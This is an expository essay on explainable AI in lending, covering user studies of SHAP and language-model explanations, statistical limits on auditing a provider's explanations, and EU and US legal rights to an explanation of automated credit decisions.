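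Participants played private lenders on an invented crowd-lending site. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with the model's predicted risk of default for each. Colours showed which entries had raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to SHAP. Participants could load more requests and test made-up ones. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how many they had got right. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

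| Stage | Online (107 people) | Supervised by video (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average, and the supervised group 2.85. Guessing would have given 1.86, so people had learned a little about the model. Some had remembered a pattern, such as high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, without noticing that another feature, such as gender, also mattered.

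The online group's ratings hardly changed while participants were getting most of the questions wrong. The ratings fell only when participants saw their results. A loan officer who reads explanations at work may never get such feedback.

The difficulty of the test may explain part of the fall. A rating of 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others, and someone who knows this can still fail to place a prediction in the right 20-point band. No group took the test without seeing SHAP scores, so the study shows that people overestimated what they knew, but it doesn't show how much the scores had taught them.

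### Fluent explanations from a language model

A language model can produce a confident paragraph explaining its answer whether or not the answer is right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such explanations in three experiments, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*.

In the first, 27 people solved RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles that involve choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. For some puzzles the explanation was a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for others it was a heatmap for DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve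 accuracy, which was 48.8%.

The second experiment gave each of 100 people ten puzzles and one of five kinds of support, with 20 people in each group. One group had no AI, and the others saw the AI's answer alone or with a paragraph, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They measured agreement, the share of the AI's right answers that people accepted, and recovery, the share of its wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. With six right answers out of ten,

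accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery.

The third experiment used the same measures on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 provided the answers, paragraphs and probabilities. The 80 participants were in four groups, one of which saw explanations written by human experts.

| Task and support | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, paragraph | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
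| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, paragraph | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, each group faced only 80 wrong answers in total. People who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of them, while people who read a paragraph recovered from 13. Across the four groups with AI support, the differences in recovery just missed statistical significance (p = .055). Accuracy didn't differ significantly between these groups either, although all four did far better than the people without AI, who got 24.6% right.

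The comparison has another weakness. The paragraphs came from Claude and the probabilities from DCNet, and each group had different puzzles, chosen so that its AI got six right. DCNet's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.

The paper's main claim changed in revision. An earlier version described a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people rely on AI more without improving their decisions, and sometimes make the decisions worse. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers posted a revision in August 2026 that kept the two recovery figures but dropped the word "persuasion". The revised paper concludes that no single kind of support works best for every task.

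The LSAT results support the revised claim. The group that read ChatGPT-5's paragraphs was significantly more accurate than every other group, and the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, which looks like a copying error, so the accuracy result is safer to rely on. Even this group left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

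Other experiments came closer to the original claim. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations made people rely on the AI more without significantly improving their accuracy. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which evaluators screened real entries to a competition for social projects. The AI's recommendations without explanations improved the evaluators' decisions. With explanations, the evaluators followed the recommendations more often but didn't decide better. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, collected 3,855 diagnoses from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

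Showing a probability instead helps only if it is informative. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, confidence scores that didn't match how often the AI was right improved accuracy by only about 2%. People were also more likely to accept wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence in it.

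### Why trust ratings don't measure credibility

Many studies ask people how much they trust an explanation, but people who trust explanations more don't always make better use of them. Suppose an AI gets 60 of 100 answers right. A reader who trusts its explanations completely accepts every answer and ends up with 60 right. A warier reader accepts 45 of the right answers, corrects 30 of the wrong ones, and ends up with 75 right, but would give the explanations a lower trust rating.

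Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the second reader's behaviour appropriate reliance: accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and classified the effects of explanations and other attempts to improve it. Seven experiments showed a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

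Making people more suspicious of a model isn't enough to make them rely on it appropriately, which means accepting its correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to the presentation of a language model's advice, all meant to improve reliance, in a study of 400 people. The changes led people to accept wrong advice less often but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

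The trust ratings collected by Cohen and colleagues also match performance poorly. On the LSAT, people rated their trust in probabilities at 4.00 out of 5 and in expert explanations at 3.80, although the group with expert explanations was more accurate. The differences in trust between the groups weren't significant, but the group that read ChatGPT-5's paragraphs was clearly the most accurate.

A trust rating also can't show whether an explanation is true of the model, because the rater sees only the explanation. A refusal letter based on February's outdated model would probably get the same ratings as a correct one. In *Critical empirical study on black-box explanations in AI*, which used a representative panel of consumers, John-Mathews (2021) found that post-hoc explanations tend to give partial and biased information, and that a provider can use them to divert attention from what it wants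 to hide. He recommends measuring what people do as well as what they report.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Explanations did raise people's accuracy in some experiments. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several, but not all of them show that people learned to spot the AI's mistakes. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 90%, any explanation that persuades the person to agree more often will raise their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that in earlier studies where explanations helped, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. In its own experiments, people working with an AI did better than either alone on every task, but showing explanations did not improve on showing only the AI's confidence.

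Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only when they help a person check the answer. Their main example is an AI that says a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but a person can follow the highlighted one in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of important features shows a loan officer what the model weighed, but doesn't help the officer check whether the applicant will repay.

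Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI performed better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, including a lending task and the income task that Weerts and colleagues had used, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the tasks.

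Experiments give better evidence when they vary how hard an explanation is to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) did this using mazes with four possible exits and an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw the AI's path highlighted, while others got it as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The researchers expected explanations, compared with the AI's answer alone, to reduce how often people accepted wrong answers more in hard mazes than in easy ones. They also expected people to accept fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check or a correct answer paid more. According to SmarterArticles' summary of the five studies, which involved 731 people, maze difficulty, explanation difficulty and payment all affected how often people accepted wrong answers.

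The LSAT results partly fit this view. A reader can compare a paragraph about an argument directly with the argument, but has to translate a paragraph about a visual puzzle back into shapes. The instructions to the two language models may also matter. Claude had to justify its chosen panel, while ChatGPT-5 had to comment on all four options, which let readers compare the case for each. The expert explanations are harder to reconcile with this view. They were also in words and about the same kind of question, yet the group that received them was much less accurate. Perhaps they were harder to check, but nobody measured this. Without a measure of how long a check takes or how often it succeeds, any result could be explained by deciding afterwards whether the explanation was checkable.

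Even in the maze, people use the explanation to check the answer rather than the model. The highlighted path proves that the exit is right even if the AI found it some other way or guessed. For this reason, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves decisions. The loan officer can't check the model's answer this way, since she can't know today whether an applicant will repay. At best, the explanation may show her that the model relied on something absurd, which would be a good reason to reconsider the refusal.

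## A rejected applicant checking a company's stated reason

The loan applicant's letter gives low income as the main reason for her refusal. A researcher with access to a model can test an explanation against its outputs for thousands of inputs, but the applicant can't run the bank's model and knows only the decision on her own application. She can start checking the stated reason only by finding out how the bank decided about other people.

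### One letter fits many models

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a rejected applicant to a guest turned away from a club by a bouncer, who blames the guest's white shoes. The guest can check that the shoes are white and that the reason is consistent with being refused, but can't check whether the bouncer stops everyone in white shoes. A bouncer who refused the guest because of skin colour could give the same reason.

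The applicant can make the same two checks. Her income is under 27,000 euros, and a low income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. But she can't check the general claim behind the letter, that the bank refuses people with incomes like hers whatever their nationality.

A rejected applicant learns little about a bank's model from her own refusal. Suppose the model uses at most her income band, her debt band and whether she is a citizen, with two possible values for each. There are then eight kinds of applicant, and a model can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. Of these, 128 refuse her. Eight of the 128 never use income, and 120 treat citizens and non-citizens differently for at least one combination of income and debt.

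A real bank is far more likely to use income than to ignore it, so it doesn't follow that 120 in 128 banks discriminate. But she can't tell from the refusal which of the 128 models the bank has, and her only other evidence is the bank's own statement in the letter. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that, in general, nobody can establish from one decision and one explanation whether the model used a feature that the provider left out of the explanation. Several studies cited by Günther and colleagues have also shown that a provider can make a discriminating model's explanations look harmless.

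Some companies already explain individual decisions to the people they affect. Facebook, for example, added a button that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a 2018 study by Andreou and colleagues that found these explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading.

When a stated reason names something missing, one test is to add the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and ask the model again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) applies this test to language models that choose between candidate answers, such as films, and then explain why they rejected one. The loan applicant could ask the bank to rerun her application with an income of 27,000, but she would have to trust its answer. She could also apply again after a pay rise, but by then the bank might have a new model. Even an approval would show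 only that more income was enough for her, and a citizen might have got the loan on 24,000.

### A pair of applicants that proves a hidden reason

Anti-discrimination groups have a way to catch the bouncer. They send several people who differ only in skin colour and compare what happens. Le Merrer and Trédan turn this into a definition. Let x stand for all the features that the provider admits to using, and s for the sensitive features that it says it doesn't use. Two applicants form an incoherent pair if they have the same x but different s, and the model C decides differently:

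C(x, s) ≠ C(x, s′).

A model that used only the admitted features would receive identical inputs for both people and return the same decision, so if the decisions differ, it must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove the converse, that any model whose decisions ever depend on the sensitive features has at least one incoherent pair.

The proof assumes both people faced the same model. If the bank retrained it between the two applications, or if the model includes randomness, the decisions could differ for that reason. The two people must also match on every admitted feature, including ones they may not know about. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a count of up to 893 features for placing Facebook advertisements, and few users could say whether they matched someone on all of them. A pair does not prove unlawful discrimination either, because a company may also hide a feature to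 protect a trade secret.

Failing to find such a pair proves much less, because one may exist among the pairs nobody tried. Trying every possible input would settle the matter, but even 24 features with only four values each give about 281 trillion inputs.

### How many pairs it takes

To see how rare incoherent pairs are in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, which describe each bank customer by 24 features. The networks classified about 77% of customers correctly as good or bad risks. The researchers treated four features as sensitive: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. They gave each of 50 customers the sensitive features of each of the other 49 in turn and counted how often the network's decision changed.

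If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the chance that n random pairs all reveal nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 1% gives the number of pairs needed for 99% confidence:

n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p).

| Feature changed | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed, as the paper gives them | Pairs needed for 99%, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 |
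| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 |

The paper's counts of 160 to 2,555 fit the formula at 99.9% confidence, not the stated 99%, and the counts for employment and age seem to have been swapped. The number needed for 99% confidence is therefore about a third lower than the paper reports.

Finding an incoherent pair could still be much harder for a particular network, because the share of incoherent pairs varied widely. For all four features, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points. If a network were one standard deviation below the average, 1.12% of its pairs would be incoherent, and an auditor would need 409 pairs. Some swaps changed nothing because the two customers had the same sex or the same age, so an auditor who chose customers with different values would need fewer pairs. When the researchers put a random value into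 one sensitive feature instead, 8.09% of the pairs were incoherent, but a company might notice such artificial profiles.

Nobody had designed these networks to discriminate, and the shares are low partly because the networks made little use of the sensitive features. Le Merrer and Trédan also work out what to expect when discrimination is stronger.

Suppose the model approves a share b of the favoured group and αb of the other. Suppose it would still approve every successful member of the other group if that person belonged to the favoured group. The share of incoherent pairs is then b(1 − α). If the bank approves half of citizens and a quarter of comparable foreigners, 25% of pairs are incoherent and an auditor needs 17 pairs for 99% confidence. If it approves 10% of citizens and 8% of foreigners, 2% are incoherent and the auditor needs 228.

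Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user has little practical chance of exposing a hidden reason, which seems right for an applicant with only one letter. A consumer organisation could submit 107 pairs of applications, unless the bank limited or blocked them.

### Checking the explanations themselves

Looking for incoherent pairs tests the decisions without using the explanations in the letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether outsiders can check the explanations too by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model within that region. In the loan letter, the region could be everyone who earns under 27,000, and the rule could be "refuse". For LIME or a gradient, the region is a neighbourhood of the applicant and the rule is a linear formula.

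The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ].

Here f is the model, g is the rule and R is the region in the explanation for applicant x. The auditor sets a threshold γ, such as 10%, and wants to know what share of all explanations have a local loss of at least γ. The auditor receives a random sample of people, each with a decision and an explanation, and can't choose whom to ask about.

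Suppose 1,000 applicants pool their letters. If the region in one letter covers 40% of applicants, about 400 of the pooled decisions fall inside it. If the bank refused 380 of those people, the rule "refuse" is wrong about 5% of the time. But if the region covers only 0.1% of applicants, about one pooled decision falls inside it, which is too few to tell whether the rule is wrong 5% or 50% of the time.

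Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest share of the data in any explanation's region the locality, λ. They prove that, for any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations with locality λ that defeat the audit unless the sample exceeds roughly

c / (ε · λ^(1 − c′ε)),

where ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances and c and c′ are constants. With a smaller sample, the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. The explanations in the proof are very simple ones, each consisting of a box-shaped region and a single decision. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from complicated rules.

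They also give a method whose estimate is accurate with high probability, given a sample of about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and uses the decisions in one half to check the explanations in the other. The tolerance ε₂ applies to the final estimate, and ε₁ allows some leeway around the threshold. For small tolerances, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so regions a tenth as large require about ten times as much data.

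With γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.5, the auditor has to distinguish explanations that are wrong 5% of the time from those that are wrong 15% of the time. The second term is 4,000 if every region covers at least 10% of applicants, but 400,000 if the smallest region covers 0.1%. A large bank has that many customers, but it would be difficult to persuade them all to share their letters.

### Why accurate regions can be tiny

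An explanation that covers a broad region is easy to audit, but a simple rule may not be accurate over such a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data on three concentric spheres that lie close together. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere has to separate the answers with a flat boundary. Over a wide region the spheres curve away from that boundary, so the explanation makes many mistakes. It can be accurate only in a patch small enough that the spheres are nearly flat.

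If the explanation is wrong for fewer than a sixth of the people in its region, such a patch covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. The share falls so quickly because the surface of a sphere extends in d − 1 directions, and making a patch a third as wide in any one of them divides its area by about three.

| Features | Largest share an accurate region can cover | Average wait for one sample in the region |
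|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 81 samples |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 19,683 samples |
| 20 | 1 in 1,162,261,467 | about 1.16 billion samples |

With 22 features, getting one sample in the region would take more than ten billion samples on average, which is more than the number of people alive. And one sample would be far too few to judge how accurate the explanation is.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of images to have the same problem, even though real data don't lie on concentric spheres. A heatmap's scores are so specific to one photograph that the linear rule they imply would probably fail on almost any other natural image.

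### Explanations that outsiders can audit

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it deserves trust. Their proofs don't establish this for explanations in general. They acknowledge that outsiders can audit anchors for tabular data with few features. The rule that the bank refuses everyone who earns under 27,000 is an anchor of this kind, and it applies to many applicants.

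The lower bound also describes the worst case for each auditor. Locality depends on the smallest region, so a single very narrow explanation makes λ tiny even if all the others are broad. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), a related paper on computing explanations, reports that its guarantee required about 10¹¹ samples on a census dataset, although about 1,000 were enough in the experiments. This gap is a reason not to treat a worst-case bound as a forecast, though it doesn't show that audits would also need far fewer samples than their bound.

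The framework doesn't cover SHAP, because a list of SHAP scores specifies neither a region nor a rule to check inside it. SHAP is no easier to audit, since a score such as "income: 0.29" gives an applicant no prediction about other people that she could compare with the company's decisions on them.

A successful audit can still miss discrimination. Suppose 1,000 applicants earn under 27,000 and the bank approves 80 of them, all citizens. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone in this group is wrong for 8% of them, which is under the 10% threshold, so the explanation passes. Yet nationality may have decided who got the 80 loans. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that a low loss is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider.

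*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) has since given a more exact account of how much data it takes to check explanations whose rule is a single decision. Its upper and lower bounds on the data needed to estimate the average decision in each person's region differ only by logarithmic factors. The bounds depend partly on the largest number of people who all lie outside one another's regions and each have someone in their own region with the opposite decision. If the applicants fall into 1,000 separate groups, each with mixed decisions, that number is 1,000, and an auditor needs data from most of the groups. If the groups are equal in size, each covers a thousandth of the applicants, so the data needed again grow roughly as 1/λ.

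They also prove that the estimates can be hard to make even for an auditor who knows the model exactly, because the average decision in a region depends on who applies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see an auditor with more access to the model as the only solution. The newer result suggests that such an auditor should also ask for the bank's applicant records.

### What a truthful provider's explanations reveal

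In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) reach a much more hopeful conclusion under different conditions. Their auditor chooses which cases to ask about, knows what type of model the provider has, and receives truthful answers. The auditor also only has to determine whether one particular feature, such as sex, ever affects the model's output.

For a linear model, one counterfactual is enough to show which features the model uses. Suppose a model approves an applicant when 3a + 4b + 0c is at least 25, and the applicant has a value of 0 for all three features. The closest point at which the decision changes is a = 3, b = 4, c = 0. The changes are always proportional to the model's weights, so a feature that doesn't change has a weight of zero. This requires a counterfactual that can change every feature by any amount, including nationality or sex. A bank's letter would normally mention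 only things that an applicant can change, so it wouldn't show whether the model uses the others.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the list of tests that led to the decision. If the list includes sex, the auditor knows the tree uses it. Otherwise, the auditor changes one of the listed values to reach another branch and asks for a new explanation. Yadav and colleagues tested this method on trees for three datasets and needed between 2 and 54 queries on average. The table gives the results for the credit card default data, where the feature in question was sex.

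| Depth of tree | Nodes in tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| 12 | 629 | 36 | 276 |
| 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All these trees used sex as a feature, so the search could stop as soon as it detected this. To show that a tree never uses a feature, the auditor may have to explore the whole tree.

The savings depend on the provider's honesty. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that no auditor can detect a provider that uses a different model for every decision and explanation. They suggest that the provider could give its model to a trusted third party, which would answer the queries instead.

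If the decisions are real and only the explanations might be false, an auditor can check some of the explanations. Suppose the bank says it refuses 95% of people in a certain region. By the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, the refusal rate in a random sample of 185 people from the region will be within ten percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time. But halving that margin of error takes about four times as many people, whereas finding an incoherent pair takes only about twice as many random pairs if such pairs are half as common. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who expects false explanations to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

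### What applicants can do together

Pooling letters is less useful when they contain counterfactuals, which describe changes that would have reversed the refusal. There are usually several such changes, and a bank can tell each applicant about a true one that makes the bank look good. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) finds that people who share only their explanations have almost no chance of detecting this. Even auditors with the bank's code may fail, because rerunning an honest method with different random numbers can change the explanations as much as deliberate selection does. Hinns and colleagues recommend setting a standard procedure for producing explanations in advance, rather than relying on people to spot selection afterwards.

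Pooling decisions is more promising. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations can measure the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions without sharing anyone's records. Each organisation queries the model with its own cases and shares only the number of cases and the number of positive decisions for each group. Adding up these counts gives the same estimate as if one auditor held all the cases.

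The team tested this on language models that classify text, for example by deciding whether a comment is toxic. When 20 auditors held very different sets of comments, their separate estimates were nearly useless. The middle 90% of the estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.14 when the sets were similar. Pooling solved that problem, but it allowed two dishonest auditors among 22 to make an unfair model look fair. The team's method collects the counts over several rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent between rounds. It never let a moderately or very unfair model pass, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, though the team assumed that the dishonest auditors didn't coordinate.

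All of this requires the provider to treat auditors like ordinary customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows that auditors can detect some false answers by checking them against their own labelled data, as long as they keep that data private. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) propose making the provider answer many more queries than needed, without the provider learning which ones the audit will use.

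If the applicant joined such a group and it found that the bank approved foreigners at a far lower rate than citizens, she would have good grounds to ask for an investigation. But foreigners might also have lower incomes on average, which could explain the difference. An incoherent pair rules out that explanation because both applications have the same income. To learn whether nationality affected her own refusal, she would need the bank's decision on an otherwise identical application from a citizen.

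## Checking by a court or by cryptographic proof

The loan applicant can't inspect the bank's model, but in the EU a court or a data protection authority can already order the bank to disclose what is needed to check her letter. Alternatively, the bank could keep the model secret from everyone and send her a mathematical proof that it computed her explanation correctly, a method that exists as a research prototype.

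### A refused phone contract in Vienna

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the credit-rating firm had to tell a woman, identified only as CK, about its automated assessment of her. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused her a 10-euro-a-month contract because the assessment rated her as not creditworthy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK this information. The firm had already told her that certain socio-demographic data were weighted equally in her score, and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had not told her enough. The firm still gave her nothing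 more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had met its obligation, so CK sued again.

Equal weighting told her very little. Suppose the score is the average of three values, for age, address and sex. A score of 40 could then come from 40, 40 and 40 or from 100, 20 and 0, and she wouldn't know which value to dispute. The Viennese court that heard her second case appointed an expert, who listed what she would need as a minimum:

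- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the formula for the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the bands within which different data receive the same value

With these, CK could recalculate her score. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was accurate.

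The Viennese court had a particular reason to want such a check. The information the firm gave CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, but the actual assessment had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

### What the explanation must convey

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice held that it does for decisions based solely on automated processing. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used them. The company must explain the decision even if its model is complicated. Sending the formula or a detailed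 account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The loan applicant's bank could do this by writing that it would have approved her loan at an income of 27,000 euros.

This right is weaker than the one the Viennese court had asked about, because the Court of Justice of the European Union did not require that the information let the person determine whether the decision was really based on it. If the Viennese court confirms that the two results differed, the firm has to explain the difference, but CK may still have to take the explanation on trust. A short explanation makes this harder to avoid, since a reader can recalculate much less from a single sentence about income than from the expert's list.

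A company can no longer decide alone what to withhold as a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. A judge may therefore see everything while CK sees only part of it and depends on the judge to do the checking.

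Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers. It said that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough and that the information must concern the individual's own case. It also warned that it could fine companies that failed to inform people or cooperate with the authority.

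### Newer duties in the EU and older ones in the United States

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers more decisions because it applies whenever an organisation decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a loan officer reads the model's score and makes the final decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The law firm Slaughter and May gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use.

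It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed many of the rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so formally the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. Reed Smith, another law firm, does not mention Article 86 in its overview of the rules that began to apply on 2 August.

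Even after December 2027, the Act may not cover the model used by the loan applicant's bank. The Act exempts private companies' high-risk systems already in use before the rules started, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its old model could stay outside the Act for years, although the GDPR would still apply to fully automated refusals.

In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation B has long required lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. It has to work out which features were responsible, and CFPB examiners found that some car lenders had not validated this step.

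### How a bank can choose among defensible explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such duties can't achieve their aims through post-hoc explanations. These duties are meant to let people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation helps with none of these. When an engineer explains a model to debug it, everyone involved wants the truth. But a bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it would prefer one she can't dispute. It also has little reason to protect its reputation with her, since they may never deal with each other again.

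The bank doesn't have to lie. Bordt and colleagues identify four things it can choose: the explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself and the background data. Their experiments show how much some of these choices matter:

| Data | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US census records | Explanation method | For one person, SHAP gave age a large score, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gain first |
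| German Credit | Which counterfactual to report | More than 100 available for every applicant |
| German Credit | Model | Fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals for a typical applicant also worked for another model |
| Diabetes patients | Model | Two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained a shared prediction differently |

In a further experiment, changing only the background data moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. The loan table shows how this can happen. The bank could compare the applicant with everyone, with other people on low incomes, or with other people who have large debts. If each kind of applicant within a group is equally common, the SHAP scores are as follows.

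| Background data | Average refusal probability | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of applicant | 0.525 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Incomes under 27,000 only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Debts over 5,000 only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. If the bank preferred not to discuss income, it could say that it compares applicants with people in similar financial circumstances, use the second row, and name debt as the main reason.

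Bordt and colleagues took their printed examples from the first few cases in each set of test data. These examples show that a bank can have a choice of explanations, but not how often that choice would change the main reason in a letter. But they found more than 100 counterfactuals for every applicant in the German data. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice suggested giving a counterfactual as the explanation, and the bank would choose which one to send.

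They also claim that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. This is convincing for scores that divide credit among features, because the division depends on the method chosen. But an explanation such as "We refuse everyone who earns under 27,000 euros" is true or false of the bank's model, whatever method the bank used to find it.

### What an examiner can demand

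Courts and authorities can examine more than the letter. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need, and a court can appoint an expert, as the one in Vienna did. Under the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination, can ask for the documentation of a high-risk system. If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether the law has been broken, they can ask the authority that supervises such systems to organise technical tests, and it must do so within a reasonable time. The officials involved must protect trade secrets, including source code. The AI Act powers raise the same question about dates as Article 86, because they concern the same high-risk systems.

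Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs the bank's explanations. She can choose her own set of applicants and measure, for example, how often the model refuses citizens and foreigners who would have repaid. Because the bank has no reason to pick explanations that reveal discrimination, they advise her to ignore the explanations and test the decisions.

With access to the source code and training data, she could also confirm that the bank ran its explanation method properly, retrain the model with different settings, and compare the results. But she still couldn't show that the bank had picked the wrong explanation from several defensible ones, or that a network that predicts well has an improper design. Bordt and colleagues also warn that fully examining a system built by a large team would take a lot of staff and money, and might not be feasible.

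Their advice is sound for an examiner looking for discrimination across all applicants, but they undervalue explanations in individual disputes, where a stated reason puts the bank's account on record. The letter says that low income counted most, so a court can have the bank rerun the application with an income of 27,000. If the model still rejects it, the applicant has evidence that the letter misled her. In CK's case, the firm's account contradicted the phone company's refusal, which showed the Viennese court that something was wrong. The court could not have found that contradiction if the firm had told her nothing.

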